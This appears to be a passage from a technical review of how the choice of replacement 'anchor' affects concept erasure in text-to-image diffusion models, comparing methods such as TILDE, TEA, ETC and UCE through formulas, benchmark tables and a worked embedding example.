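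Wen and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Realistic images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible latents, and an edit should move the model along this surface, not off it. They prove that an empty prompt or a badly chosen anchor almost always pushes the model off the surface. However, they assume that such anchors push in a roughly random direction, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every direction leads off a thin surface. Their second theorem concerns good anchors, which they define as those that push the model mostly along the surface. Both theorems therefore assume much of what they conclude, and the case for AutoAnchor rests mainly on the experiments.

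## The case for not fixing a replacement

Even when an algorithm finds the anchor, the edited model still has to imitate it. The alternative is to specify only what the model must stop drawing and leave the replacement unspecified. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach by describing a perfect erasure as a model trained from scratch on the same data without any images of the concept. Such a model would respond to "corgi" with whatever it had learned from the remaining images, since nobody would have trained it to draw a dachshund instead.

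Fuchi and Takagi (2024) start from the same ideal in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*. They object that people or language models usually choose the anchor without clear guidelines for what makes a good one.

But retraining a model to find out what the ideal one would draw takes too much compute, so a method without an anchor needs some other guide. That guide may bring back the choice of replacement in another form.

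### Pushing away from four photographs

Fuchi and Takagi edit the text encoder and leave the U-Net alone. For captions that name the erased concept, they reverse ordinary diffusion training and maximize the error in the noise prediction:

‖ε − ε(x, T′(y))‖²

Here x is a photograph of the concept with noise ε added, y is a caption that names the concept, and T′ is the edited text encoder. The formula contains no anchor. Four photographs and four or five passes through them are enough, and the edit takes less than 10 seconds.

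A similar approach had failed for Heng and Soh. Fuchi and Takagi limit the damage to other concepts by stopping training early. They expect a small change to the encoder to move a concept no further than to a similar concept.

Their sample images mostly fit that expectation. After erasure, "Snoopy" produced a dog, "Grumpy Cat" an ordinary cat, "Eiffel Tower" a different tower, and "Banana" something like other fruit. With ESD, "Eiffel Tower" produced unrelated pictures, and with UCE, which used "Paris" as the anchor, it produced views of the city. Without an anchor, the model often drew the broader category that a developer might have chosen anyway.

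The photographs also affected the result. When Fuchi and Takagi replaced the real photographs with four generated images, "Eiffel Tower" produced buildings instead of towers, and some pictures were hard to identify. They prefer the towers but acknowledge that this preference is largely subjective. When they used two photographs, or random noise instead, "Eiffel Tower" still produced the Eiffel Tower.

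The method also failed to remove "church" and "parachute". Fuchi and Takagi suggest that "church" covers too large a region of the encoder's space for a small change to move the word out of it. This evidence comes mainly from sample images, so it doesn't show how often an erased concept gets a sensible replacement.

### Marking a boundary in the text encoder

In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) use example prompts to show the text encoder what is allowed. They call these "anchor prompts", but "safe prompts" is clearer here because the prompts are not meant as replacements. To erase nudity, they had a language model write 50 prompts that describe it and five safe versions of each. One safe version of "topless woman in garden" is "woman in floral summer dress in garden".

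Text Encoder Alignment (TEA) then trains two networks against each other. A small network called a discriminator receives the embedding of one token at a time and estimates the probability, D, that it came from a nude prompt. The text encoder changes to make the discriminator fail. For nudity, the encoder minimizes

0.5 · [−log(1 − D(h))] + 1.0 · [1 − cos(k′, k)]

averaged over tokens. Here h is a token's embedding in a nude prompt, and k and k′ are a token's embeddings in a safe prompt before and after the edit. The first term pushes nude prompts across the boundary that the discriminator has drawn, and the second keeps safe prompts where they were. The U-Net doesn't change, and training takes about five seconds.

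Farashah and colleagues justify this with an inequality:

risk(nude prompts) ≤ risk(safe prompts) + ½d

The risk is the probability that a prompt produces nudity. The distance d measures how well the best available classifier could separate the embeddings of safe prompts from those of nude prompts. If the safe prompts stay safe and no classifier can tell the two sets apart, the nude prompts must be safe too.

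No term in the training objective matches "topless woman in garden" to its own safe version. Farashah and colleagues therefore describe the safe prompts as marking one side of a boundary, not as a replacement. If they are right, erasure shouldn't depend on the clothes that the safe prompts mention. They tested this with a second set of safe prompts that had no clothing words. In this set, the safe version of "Naked woman standing at the beach" was "woman standing at the beach".

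The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three collections of prompts designed to get around an erasure. The first four columns show the percentage of prompts that still produced detectable nudity. The last two measure quality on 1,000 ordinary captions.

| Safe prompts | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 93.20 | 98.13 | 86.40 | 92.58 | – | 31.51 |
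| Substitutes, such as dresses and robes | 1.20 | 0.00 | 2.21 | 1.14 | 46.50 | 30.65 |
| Nudity words deleted | 4.00 | 0.93 | 2.57 | 2.50 | 45.36 | 30.65 |

Deleting the words made little difference to quality, and both versions removed nearly all nudity. Deletion roughly doubled the average nudity rate, however, and Farashah and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous prompts such as "a woman taking a bath". Superclass anchors have the same overlap.

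The test shows that TEA doesn't need a named garment, but not that it works without a replacement. "Woman standing at the beach" still describes a complete picture, and the nudity detector doesn't identify whether the woman in it wears a dress. A direct test would compare what the women wear in images from the two edited models.

The mathematics also implies a replacement. Farashah and colleagues prove that, in the ideal solution, the embeddings of nude and safe prompts have identical distributions. Because the U-Net receives only the embeddings, the two sets of prompts would then produce the same distribution of pictures. Concept Ablation is designed to produce nearly the same match between an erased concept and its anchor. In TEA, the whole collection of safe prompts, rather than any single one, acts as the anchor.

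Results for celebrities are consistent with this. After Farashah and colleagues erased one, five or ten celebrities, the edited model drew other people in their place. At least 96.8 percent of images for the erased names still contained a face, compared with 66 to 74 percent for ESD.

TEA also resists adversarial prompts well, but the boundary may not be the reason. On the same three collections, TEA left nudity in 1.14 percent of images, and two other methods that edit the text encoder left it in 1.18 and 1.38 percent. UCE and ESD, which edit the U-Net, left it in 43.36 and 32.62 percent. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA reduced the rate from 42.79 to 7.49 percent, but Farashah and colleagues compared the two sets of safe prompts only on version 1.4.

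### Making unwanted images less likely

TILDE, short for "TILt-based Distributional Erasure", defines the goal of erasure as a probability distribution over images. Let p(x|y) be the probability that the original model draws image x for prompt y, and let E(x) be a penalty that grows as the image looks more like the erased concept. Among all models whose average penalty stays below a chosen limit, George and colleagues look for the one closest to the original in KL divergence. The solution is

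p*(x|y) = p(x|y) · exp(−βE(x)) / Z(y)

where β sets the strength of the erasure and Z(y) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. If two images have no penalty and one was twice as likely as the other before the erasure, it is still twice as likely afterward.

TILDE's goal is to keep the original pictures for "corgi" but penalize those that show corgis, making them much rarer, rather than to substitute the pictures for another prompt. ESD's derivation applies a similar penalty to the pictures for an empty prompt. TILDE's penalty applies to the image whatever the prompt, so a model that fully met the goal would also draw fewer corgis for "dog". In practice, George and colleagues train mainly on prompts that name the erased concept.

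The penalty comes from CLIP. If s is an image's average similarity to a few descriptions of the concept, such as "a photo of Pikachu", then

E(x) = 0 if s ≤ τ, and λ(exp(α(s − τ)) − 1) if s > τ

The threshold τ exempts images that only slightly resemble the concept. For characters, George and colleagues set τ to 0.22 and α to 10, and tried λ from 0.5 to 5, with β included in λ.

As a rough calculation, suppose 90 percent of the original model's images for "Pikachu" show Pikachu, each with a similarity of 0.30, and the rest fall below the threshold. At λ = 1, Pikachu would still appear in about 73 percent of images. At λ = 5, each Pikachu image becomes about 460 times less likely, so Pikachu appears in about 2 percent of images. The other 98 percent are the kinds of images the original model produced when it failed to draw Pikachu, so its mistakes become the replacement.

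George and colleagues approximate this distribution by training a small add-on to the U-Net. The edited model generates an image from a prompt that names the concept. At a few denoising steps, the method estimates the finished image and calculates which change would lower its penalty. Training then adjusts the difference between the edited and original models' denoising steps to match that change. The technique is adapted from generative flow networks and is meant to generate each image in proportion to its new probability. When George and colleagues instead trained the model only to minimize the penalty for Pikachu, accuracy on unrelated concepts fell to 33 percent, compared with 88 percent for TILDE.

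TILDE was tested against ten other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a vision-language model checking each image. The table compares it with two methods that use anchors. "Removed" is the percentage of images generated for the erased concept that no longer show it, and "related" is the percentage of images generated for related concepts that are still correct.

| Method | Objects: removed | Objects: related | Characters: removed | Characters: related | Styles: removed | Styles: related |
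|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 62 | 87 | 92 | 57 | 29 | 93 |
| Concept Ablation | 61 | 91 | 97 | 59 | 86 | 72 |
| TILDE | 97 | 72 | 99 | 64 | 88 | 76 |

TILDE did slightly better than Concept Ablation on both measures for styles and for characters, a category that includes celebrities. For objects, it removed far more of the target concepts but damaged related concepts more. The average also leaves out "dog", which George and colleagues report separately. TILDE removed dogs from 94 percent of images and kept 59 percent of related images correct, compared with 84 and 96 percent for UCE.

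For some objects, TILDE's replacement pictures also fit the prompt poorly. After George and colleagues erased "banana", TILDE's CLIP score for banana prompts was 22.6. DUO, a method trained on comparisons between wanted and unwanted images, scored 29.4 and removed bananas at least as completely. So the missing banana alone can't explain TILDE's low score. The gap was much smaller for Pikachu, where TILDE scored 29.9 and DUO scored 30.9.

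George and colleagues also tested how close TILDE comes to their ideal of a model never trained on the concept. For each of three artists, Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a collection of styles that left out that artist's and used the result as a reference. TILDE's average distance from the references was 130, compared with 138 for UCE and 152 for Concept Ablation. But Stable Diffusion had already learned all three styles before this fine-tuning, so the references aren't free of them. The small gap between TILDE and UCE is weak evidence that TILDE comes closer to real removal.

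TILDE also depends on a judgment about which images are harmless. George and colleagues recommend setting the threshold so that 90 to 95 percent of images for harmless prompts fall below it, and someone has to choose those prompts. After Pikachu was erased, 76 percent of images for related characters were correct with the threshold, but only 8 percent were without it. TILDE can work without a retain set, but adding one made up of prompts about related characters raised the figure from 76 to 84 percent.

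### Anchor-free in name

A method called "anchor-free" may still use replacements if its developers use "anchor" to mean something else. *Erasing Thousands of Concepts* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, ETC, that needs no predefined anchor concepts, but it uses "anchors" to mean the retain set, the concepts that should stay unchanged. ETC still replaces every erased concept with a blend of three other concepts.

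To erase the actor Chris Evans, for example, ETC places his name in thousands of sentences and records how its embedding varies. It fits a probability distribution to these embeddings and does the same for Tom Cruise, Leonardo DiCaprio and Chris Hemsworth. It then finds the linear map and shift that bring Evans's distribution as close as possible to the other three combined. This map is too simple to reproduce three separate clusters, so the result falls between them, and the model draws a face that doesn't clearly belong to any of the three actors. With a more flexible map, the model drew recognizable pictures of the individual actors. In this report's terms, ETC replaces Evans with a blend of sibling anchors.

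ETC doesn't need a list of concepts to retain. It creates its examples of what to leave unchanged by adding random noise to embeddings from the unlikely edges of the erased concept's own distribution. When Seo and colleagues erased 50 celebrities using these examples, a face-recognition program correctly identified 89.4 percent of images of other celebrities, compared with 89.5 percent when they used hand-chosen similar concepts.

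The replacement still affected the results. With a generic anchor such as "a person", the erased celebrities were recognizable in 0.17 percent of images, close to the 0.24 percent with the blend. But accuracy for the other celebrities was 86.5 percent with the generic anchor and 89.4 percent with the blend, compared with 90.9 percent for the unedited model.

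## Does a closer replacement do less damage to other concepts?

Several methods assume that an anchor close to the erased concept does less damage than a distant one, and the small loss that Seo and colleagues saw with "a person" fits that assumption. The closed-form edit gives a mathematical reason to expect this. Two research groups have tested it by erasing the same concept several times with different hand-picked anchors. The test results match the mathematical prediction for most kinds of anchor, but not for anchors that are broader categories.

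### What the closed-form edit predicts

The argument is easiest to follow for TIME, with one erased concept and no retain set. As before, c is the erased concept, a is the anchor and λ penalizes changes to the matrix W. TIME looks for the change Δ that minimizes

‖Δc − W(a − c)‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to Δ is zero. With I for the identity matrix, this gives

Δ(ccᵀ + λI) = W(a − c)cᵀ

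Multiplying cᵀ by the term in brackets only rescales it, by a factor of ‖c‖² + λ. The solution is therefore

Δ = W(a − c)cᵀ / (‖c‖² + λ)

This is the one-concept case of the general formula that Gandikota and colleagues give when they introduce UCE. A neighbor concept with embedding n then shifts by

Δn = W(a − c) · (c·n) / (‖c‖² + λ)

where the dot product c·n is large when the two embeddings are similar.

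As in SPEED's formula, the anchor sets the size and direction of the shift. Without a retain set, which words are affected depends only on their similarity to the erased concept. Gandikota and colleagues describe this kind of spillover in TIME, where an edit that makes the model draw doctors as women might also change how it draws teachers. Raising λ would reduce the spillover but shrink the intended change in the same proportion.

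### A worked example

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, W leaves them unchanged, and λ is 0. Let "corgi" be c = (1, 0) and "poodle" be n = (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.8, so "poodle" shifts by 0.8 times the distance from "corgi" to the anchor.

| Anchor for "corgi" | Embedding | Distance from "corgi" | Shift of "poodle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | (0.98, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.16 |
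| Superclass, if "dog" lies midway between the two breeds | (0.95, 0.32) | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Sibling, such as "dachshund" | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Unrelated, such as "ground" | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 1.13 |

In this example, the edit replaces the corgi part of every word with an equal amount of the anchor. "Poodle" starts as 0.8 of "corgi" plus a remainder of (0, 0.6). If the anchor is "ground", "poodle" becomes 0.8 of "ground" plus the same remainder, or (0, 1.4), which points in the same direction as "ground". If the anchor is the synonym, "poodle" becomes about (0.78, 0.76), which is close to its original direction.

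Words that have little in common with "corgi" shift fairly little whatever the anchor. A word whose dot product with "corgi" is 0.1 shifts by 0.14 when the anchor is "ground", which is less than "poodle" shifts when the anchor is a synonym for "corgi".

In this example, "corgi" shifts by the full distance to the anchor and "poodle" shifts by 80 percent of that distance, whichever anchor is used. A closer anchor therefore does less damage only because it moves "corgi" less, which is an advantage only if the smaller move still stops the model from drawing corgis. Moving "corgi" to "dachshund" may be enough, but moving it to a synonym clearly isn't.

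### What the example leaves out

The example has no retain set, but having one, as UCE does, doesn't necessarily protect every concept in it. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* that a retained concept moves at least ρ times as far as the erased one, where ρ measures how much the two still overlap after the formula accounts for the whole retain set. The value of ρ doesn't depend on the anchor. When many retained concepts overlap with the erased one, the formula has to compromise between them, and a better anchor reduces the damage only by reducing how far the erased concept moves.

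A hard constraint, as in SPEED and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' method, avoids this compromise but can do more damage to concepts it doesn't protect. If the edit in the example must keep "poodle" fixed and still move "corgi" all the way to "ground", the unprotected "dachshund" shifts by 2.26 instead of 1.13. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so an edit has much more room to avoid both breeds. Li and colleagues combine SPEED's constraint with a penalty on the size of the change, which limits this side effect.

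Even a hard constraint protects only the embeddings on the list. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues erased ten object classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. In theory, this should not have affected the other nine classes, but a classifier's accuracy on them fell by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 6.7 points for UCE. They attribute this loss to the text encoder, which adds information about a word's position and about the words around it. The embedding of "poodle" in a real prompt therefore differs slightly from the one the constraint protects. On Flux, they avoided the position problem by editing the encoder's first layer, and the loss was 0.6 points.

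In their method, the developer lists some safe concepts, and the anchor is the blend of them closest to the erased concept. A longer list generally allows a closer anchor and a smaller change to the model. But the formula sets no minimum distance, so if some blend matched "corgi" exactly, the edit would replace "corgi" with itself and change nothing. The comparison with UCE doesn't test the choice of anchor separately, because the new method also adds the hard constraint.

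The example also measures damage as a distance, but users see only the images. The U-Net has many cross-attention matrices, and each stretches some differences between words and shrinks others. The rest of the network then turns the result into an image, which doesn't have to change gradually, as Bui and colleagues found when they blended two dog breeds. A neighboring concept could therefore shift some distance without visible harm and then change suddenly.

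### The NetFive study

Bui and colleagues built a test set called NetFive to measure how erasing one concept affects others. It contains 25 ImageNet classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has a main concept, such as "English springer", and four related ones.

The related concepts in NetFive were chosen from a classifier's ten best guesses for each of 500 generated images of the main concept. For English springers, the guesses included "Clumber spaniel" for 315 images, "English setter" for 160, "Blenheim spaniel" for 45 and "Border collie" for 39. Closeness in NetFive therefore reflects how easily a classifier confuses pictures of two concepts, whereas the closed-form edit depends on how similar the words' embeddings are.

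After each erasure, they generated 500 images for every concept and recorded how often the classifier's top five predictions included the correct class. The damage to a concept is the drop in this rate compared with the original model.

They began with the empty-prompt anchor. Erasing "English springer" reduced its own rate to zero and substantially lowered the rates for the other dogs, but left nearly everything outside the group unchanged. Erasing "Taylor Swift", "Van Gogh", "gun" or "nudity", none of which is in NetFive, also had little effect on most of the 25 classes. The classifier's confidence scores, which are more sensitive, showed weak effects on more distant concepts. This fits the formula, in which damage fades with distance but has no sharp cutoff.

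Erasing one concept could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. Similarity alone can't explain this, because the dot product c·n is the same whichever concept is erased. The two concepts may lie at different distances from the anchor, or the model may draw one of them less reliably.

#### Seven anchors for each concept

Bui and colleagues then chose one concept from each group and erased each with seven anchors in turn: a synonym, two related concepts, a superclass, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. They found the synonyms with ChatGPT, thesauruses and image searches, and checked them by generating pictures. "Waste collection vehicle" qualified as a synonym for "garbage truck" because the classifier's top five predictions included "garbage truck" for every picture generated from that phrase.

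The damage stayed within the group whatever the anchor, as the formula predicts. Synonyms did the least damage but were the worst at removing the concept. Unrelated anchors did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Among the anchors that removed the concept well, siblings preserved the other concepts best in all five groups. Examples of siblings are "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" and "moving van" or "school bus" for "garbage truck".

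Apart from the superclasses, this is the same order as in the worked example (synonym, sibling, unrelated concept). The empty prompt seems to behave like any other distant anchor. The comparison gave the same patterns on Stable Diffusion 2, which has different training data and a different text encoder.

The study's top-five score may make sibling anchors look better than they are. If redirecting "English springer" to "Clumber spaniel" makes English setters look a little like Clumber spaniels, "English setter" may still be among the classifier's top five guesses. If the anchor is the empty prompt and the setters become less like dogs, it probably won't be. Bui and colleagues reasonably use five guesses because classifiers often confuse similar breeds, but the score can miss the drift toward a similar breed that a sibling anchor would cause.

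The other is that some of the sibling anchors are among the concepts tested. "Clumber spaniel" is one of the four neighbors of "English springer". The closed-form edit wouldn't protect it. In the worked example, "dachshund" shifts by 0.51 when it is the anchor, as much as "poodle" does. But output matching often includes a term that protects a chosen prompt. If that term covered the anchor in this study, as it does in AGE, it directly protected one of the four neighbors. Leaving the anchor out of the average would remove this advantage.

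#### Concepts that any erasure damages

The model got worse at drawing "oboe" and "bell cote" after every erasure, with every kind of anchor. The original model drew most NetFive concepts recognizably in nearly all images, but these two in only about 60 to 80 percent. When the score counted only the classifier's top prediction, replacing any erased concept with an empty prompt lowered the rate for "oboe" by more than 30 points.

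Similarity can't explain why erasing "Taylor Swift" would damage oboes. More likely, the model never learned to draw oboes well. If many of its oboes were barely recognizable before the erasure, a small change in the weights could make them unrecognizable, while a well-learned concept such as "school bus" could remain recognizable after the same change.

The results on Stable Diffusion 2 support this explanation. The two sensitive concepts there were "bell cote" and "projector", which that model drew poorly, and "oboe" was no longer sensitive. The damage therefore seems to affect concepts that each model has learned badly, and a closer anchor did not prevent it. A developer who cares about such concepts would do better to add them to the retain set, even if they are unrelated to the erased one.

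### Hand-picked anchors in the AdvAnchor study

Before designing AdvAnchor, Zhao and colleagues used output matching to study anchors that varied in both wording and meaning. For the simplest anchors, they asked ChatGPT for a single word or name: the concept closest to the erased one, its parent class, something it imitates, or the concept least like it.

They measured how similar an anchor was to the erased concept by comparing the pictures the two prompts produced. They tested removal on 1,000 images of the erased concept. To test preservation, they used 1,859 images covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes for objects, and 2,000 images in the other eight styles for artists' styles. Training the same erasure more than once gave noticeably different results, so they averaged three runs.

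More similar anchors often preserved other concepts better, which agrees with the NetFive study. Most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are unrelated to any one erased object, so the object test's average mainly reflects widespread damage. NetFive shows the effect on closely related concepts more clearly.

#### Adding a shared sentence

Zhao and colleagues also placed the erased concept and its anchor in the same surrounding text. The short version used a template such as "A picture of a Van Gogh's painting" and swapped the artist's name for the anchor in the second prompt. The long version put the same long sentence, written by ChatGPT, in front of both. Longer shared text generally preserved other concepts better.

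The formula suggests that the edit preserves poodles better because it has become partly tied to the shared sentence, rather than simply because two prompts that share most of their words are more alike. Suppose, as a rough model, that the sentence adds a component of length 2 to each embedding, in a new direction at right angles to the others. The edit still moves the full corgi prompt all the way to its anchor, but it moves "corgi" or "poodle" alone only a fifth as far as before. The erasure is therefore also weaker in prompts without that sentence.

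The effect reverses when prompts contain the long sentence. A prompt that puts "poodle" after the sentence moves 96 percent as far as the corgi prompt, compared with 80 percent without the sentence, because the shared text makes the two prompts more alike. If real models behave similarly, the benefit of a long sentence would appear only in tests whose prompts don't contain it. A fair test would check both removal and preservation, using prompts with and without the sentence.

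#### Leaving out the defining features

The most useful comparison used one-sentence descriptions written by ChatGPT as anchors. The first kind described the anchor word's appearance, including features it shared with the erased concept. The second kind followed the same instructions but had to leave out the erased concept's defining features. The second kind usually did better than the other anchors at both removing the target concept and preserving others.

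An anchor that improves both erasure and preservation is hard to explain by distance alone, since moving the erased concept less should preserve more but remove less. The direction of W(a − c) may explain the result. If the anchor shares everything with a corgi except its pointed ears and fox-like face, the edit mostly removes those features. A poodle receives part of the same change but lacks those features, so it should show little damage. Redirecting "corgi" to "ground" would also remove fur, legs and other features that poodles need. Two edits could therefore move "poodle" equally far but do very different amounts of visible damage.

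AdvAnchor's learned anchors also suggest that damage to other concepts depends on more than the replacement's distance from the erased concept. Anchors at least as far away as an empty prompt still preserved other styles slightly better than SDD did.

### Why superclasses don't fit

If "dog" lies close to the individual breeds, the formula predicts that it will do less damage than a sibling. Bui and colleagues expected "dog" to disturb the model less than an empty prompt when they erased "English springer". In the NetFive study, however, redirecting to "dog" damaged related breeds, and redirecting "French horn" to "musical instrument horn" damaged related instruments. Siblings did better in both groups.

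Redirecting a concept to its superclass also erased it less completely. Bui and colleagues report figures of 83, 91 and 78 percent for "garbage truck" redirected to "truck", "French horn" to "musical instrument horn" and "cassette player" to "audio device". They label these as detection rates, but the figures are probably reductions in detection, because they also describe the loss of erasing performance as small. Detection rates this high would mean that the erasures mostly failed.

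Either way, superclasses did worse than siblings on both measures. This is compatible with the formula, under which "poodle" moves in fixed proportion to "corgi", because a concept can move far without disappearing. "Dog" might lie farther from "English springer" than "Clumber spaniel" does, since the two spaniel breeds have a lot in common and "dog" is a general word that appears in all sorts of captions. Redirecting to "dog" would then do more damage, and some springers would remain because springers are dogs. The worked example only assumes that "dog" lies midway, and Bui and colleagues sort their anchors by kind, not by measured distance.

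The direction of the shift could matter too. A shift toward "dog" may remove the details that distinguish breeds, and neighboring breeds would receive part of that shift. ImageNet has labels for many breeds but none for an ordinary dog, so losing those details would lower accuracy on its classifier even if every picture still showed a healthy-looking dog. Whether that counts as serious damage depends on what users need.

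Another experiment by Bui and colleagues suggests the opposite. They used AGE with three different vocabularies to erase all 25 NetFive concepts at once. One vocabulary was a short, handmade list of related words, including broad ones such as "dog", "car" and "instrument". The table shows how often the correct class was among the classifier's top five guesses, averaged over the 25 erased concepts and over 25 similar concepts that the model was meant to keep.

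| Vocabulary | Erased concepts | Similar concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no erasure | 96.7% | 97.6% |
| Handmade list | 31.4% | 91.1% |
| ImageNet class names | 34.4% | 88.0% |
| Common English words | 19.8% | 65.6% |

The handmade list preserved similar concepts best, and it removed slightly more than the ImageNet names did. If AGE mostly chose the broad words, superclass anchors can protect similar concepts well. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the anchor choice, because AGE also protects and blends its anchors. The ImageNet list also contains the erased concepts themselves, so AGE could redirect one erased breed to another.

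The evidence against superclasses is therefore fairly weak. It comes from five erased concepts with one superclass each, and Zhao and colleagues found that results can vary noticeably between training runs. Their conclusions are about similarity in general, not superclasses specifically. The anchor comparison by Zhang and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because it groups superclasses with the empty prompt. Some developers, including Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, still prefer superclasses to siblings.

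### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would measure each anchor's distance from the erased concept before any editing. It would use W(a − c) in every cross-attention layer for a closed-form edit and the difference in noise predictions for output matching. For each erased concept, it would include several superclasses and several siblings, with some superclasses closer than some siblings. If damage depended only on distance, the two kinds of anchor would do equal damage at equal distances. If superclasses still did more, something other than distance would have to be the cause, such as the direction of the shift.

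As with SELECT, a fair comparison also needs equal removal for every anchor, for example until the erased concept appears in only 5 percent of images. With some superclasses, the rate might never fall that low, which would be a reason not to use them.

The test neighbors should not include the anchors or any concept in the retain set. Researchers should score them by the classifier's top prediction as well as its top five, and compare each picture with the one the original model produced from the same noise. This would show whether a setter had merely drifted toward another spaniel-like breed. A final condition could use "dog" with the erased breed filtered out of the anchor images. If this version fully removed the breed but still harmed its neighbors, the overlap between "dog" and the erased breed could not be the cause.

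## Does the choice of replacement decide how completely a concept is removed?

A poor anchor can leave the erased concept almost untouched. Wen and colleagues give the example of redirecting "nude" to "naked", which changes little because the two words produce nearly the same pictures. They also warn against unrelated anchors, expecting "Mickey Mouse" to work no better than noise as an anchor for "nude" because it gives the model no meaningful guidance. Experiments support their point about synonyms, but unrelated anchors sometimes remove a concept very well. How much the anchor matters depends heavily on the editing method.

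### Five kinds of anchor compared

Zhang and colleagues erased ten concepts, including cats, knives, Pikachu and the Eiffel Tower, and changed only the anchor between runs. Each concept had six sibling anchors and two anchors of every other kind. To measure removal, they compared the model's response to the concept before and after the edit. A suppression of 0.10 means the response fell by 10 percent. They measured damage to other concepts in the same way.

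| Kind of anchor | Examples for "cat" | Suppression | Damage to neighbors | Damage to unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | kitten, house cat | 0.042 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Similar in looks | tiger, lynx | 0.101 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Generic or empty | animal, empty prompt | 0.129 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| Sibling | raccoon, wolf | 0.155 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| Unrelated | chair, airplane | 0.253 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

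Unrelated anchors suppressed the erased concept most but also did the most damage, while overlapping anchors suppressed it least and did the least damage. Sibling anchors did only slightly better than generic or empty anchors on both measures.

The effects all look small, probably because of the scale. The response seems to be a CLIP similarity, which never gets close to zero because even an unrelated picture has some similarity to any word. In the nine-object test, a sibling anchor reduced recognizable dogs to 3 percent of images but lowered the CLIP score for "dog" by only 16 percent. A suppression of 0.155 could therefore mean that siblings removed most of the concepts.

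The same scale is biased toward unrelated anchors. A picture of a chair fits the word "cat" less well than a picture of a raccoon does, so "chair" gets a higher suppression score even if neither picture contains a cat. This may explain part of the gap between siblings and unrelated anchors. Counting the images in which a classifier still detects a cat would be a better test. "Ground" did very badly by that measure as an anchor for "cat" in the nine-object test, although it is unrelated to cats.

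### How the combined score favors siblings

Zhang and colleagues prefer siblings because of a score that combines removal and damage:

score = min(S / τ, 1) · (1 − D)

Here S is suppression, D is the combined damage to other concepts, and τ is the level of suppression that counts as enough. Once S reaches τ, only damage affects the score. Siblings had the highest average score across the ten concepts.

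It makes sense to stop rewarding removal once the concept is gone, but the ranking then depends on τ. The averages in the table give a rough illustration, with neighbor damage as D. At τ = 0.15, siblings score 0.98 and unrelated anchors 0.95. At τ = 0.20, siblings fall to 0.76 and unrelated anchors stay at 0.95. The order changes at about τ = 0.16.

The published scores use a separate threshold for each concept, so this calculation doesn't reproduce them. In the nine-object test, Zhang and colleagues generally set the threshold at 80 percent of the best suppression that any anchor achieved. Applying that rule to the averages here gives a threshold of 0.20, at which unrelated anchors would win.

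### Where in the network an erasure takes effect

Zhang and colleagues also investigated why some concepts are harder to erase than others. They used causal tracing, which changes one part of a network at a time to see how much each part contributes to a result.

They first erased a concept with SPEED and checked that a classifier recognized it in fewer than 3 percent of images. They then took the original model, replaced one of its 16 cross-attention layers with the matching layer from the edited model, and measured how far the response to the concept fell. They repeated this for every layer. If p is a layer's share of the total fall, the dispersion of the concept is

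exp(−Σ p log p) / 16

The numerator is the effective number of layers involved. If only one layer contributes, the numerator is 1 and the dispersion is about 0.06. If all 16 contribute equally, the dispersion is 1.

They did this for about 100 concepts in each of three categories and also erased each concept with seven kinds of anchor. The residual is the share of the original response that remained, averaged over those anchors. An anchor counted as a failure if it reduced the response by less than 0.035.

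| Category | Dispersion | Share of the strongest layer | Residual | Failed anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 0.23 | 72% | 0.07 | 3% |
| Objects | 0.63 | 26% | 0.81 | 11% |
| Artists' styles | 0.66 | 24% | 0.86 | 35% |

The erasure works mainly through about four layers for celebrities and about ten for objects and styles. Zhang and colleagues link this difference to how much the choice of anchor matters. If a celebrity's likeness depends on a few layers, almost any anchor that changes those layers will remove it. A style that draws on many layers is more likely to survive in some of them.

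But the residuals for celebrities and objects are probably on different scales. Zhang and colleagues also report the average fall in the response, which was 0.877 for celebrities, 0.055 for objects and 0.043 for styles. If 7 percent of the celebrity response remained after a fall of 0.877, the response must have started at about 0.94. The same calculation gives about 0.29 for objects and 0.30 for styles. The celebrity value matches the face-recognition program's accuracy on the unedited model, and the other two look like CLIP similarities.

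Celebrity erasure is measured by recognition rate, which can fall to zero, and object erasure by CLIP similarity, which can't. A residual of 0.81 may therefore describe an object that has largely disappeared, and much of the gap between celebrities and objects could come from the difference in measures. The failure rates are also hard to compare, because a fall of 0.035 is about 4 percent of the starting value for celebrities but 12 percent for objects. The dispersion figures may be affected too. Recognition may not drop until a face has changed a lot, which would concentrate the effect in a few layers, whereas small random changes in CLIP similarity would spread it across many.

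Other evidence confirms that celebrities can be easy to erase with almost any anchor. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* reports erasing 100 celebrities with the empty prompt, "car" or "cat" as the anchor. The face-recognition program still identified them in 4.2 to 4.5 percent of images, depending on the anchor. But the choice of anchor also makes little difference when this method erases objects, so the result doesn't show that celebrities are a special case.

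### What the correlations show

Comparing concepts within a category avoids the problem of different scales. In each category, concepts with higher dispersion tended to have higher residuals, with correlations of 0.41 for styles, 0.40 for objects and 0.37 for celebrities. These correlations are modest, since dispersion accounts for only about 13 to 17 percent of the variation in residuals. When Zhang and colleagues used ranks, which limit the influence of extreme cases, the correlations fell to 0.39, 0.30 and 0.27.

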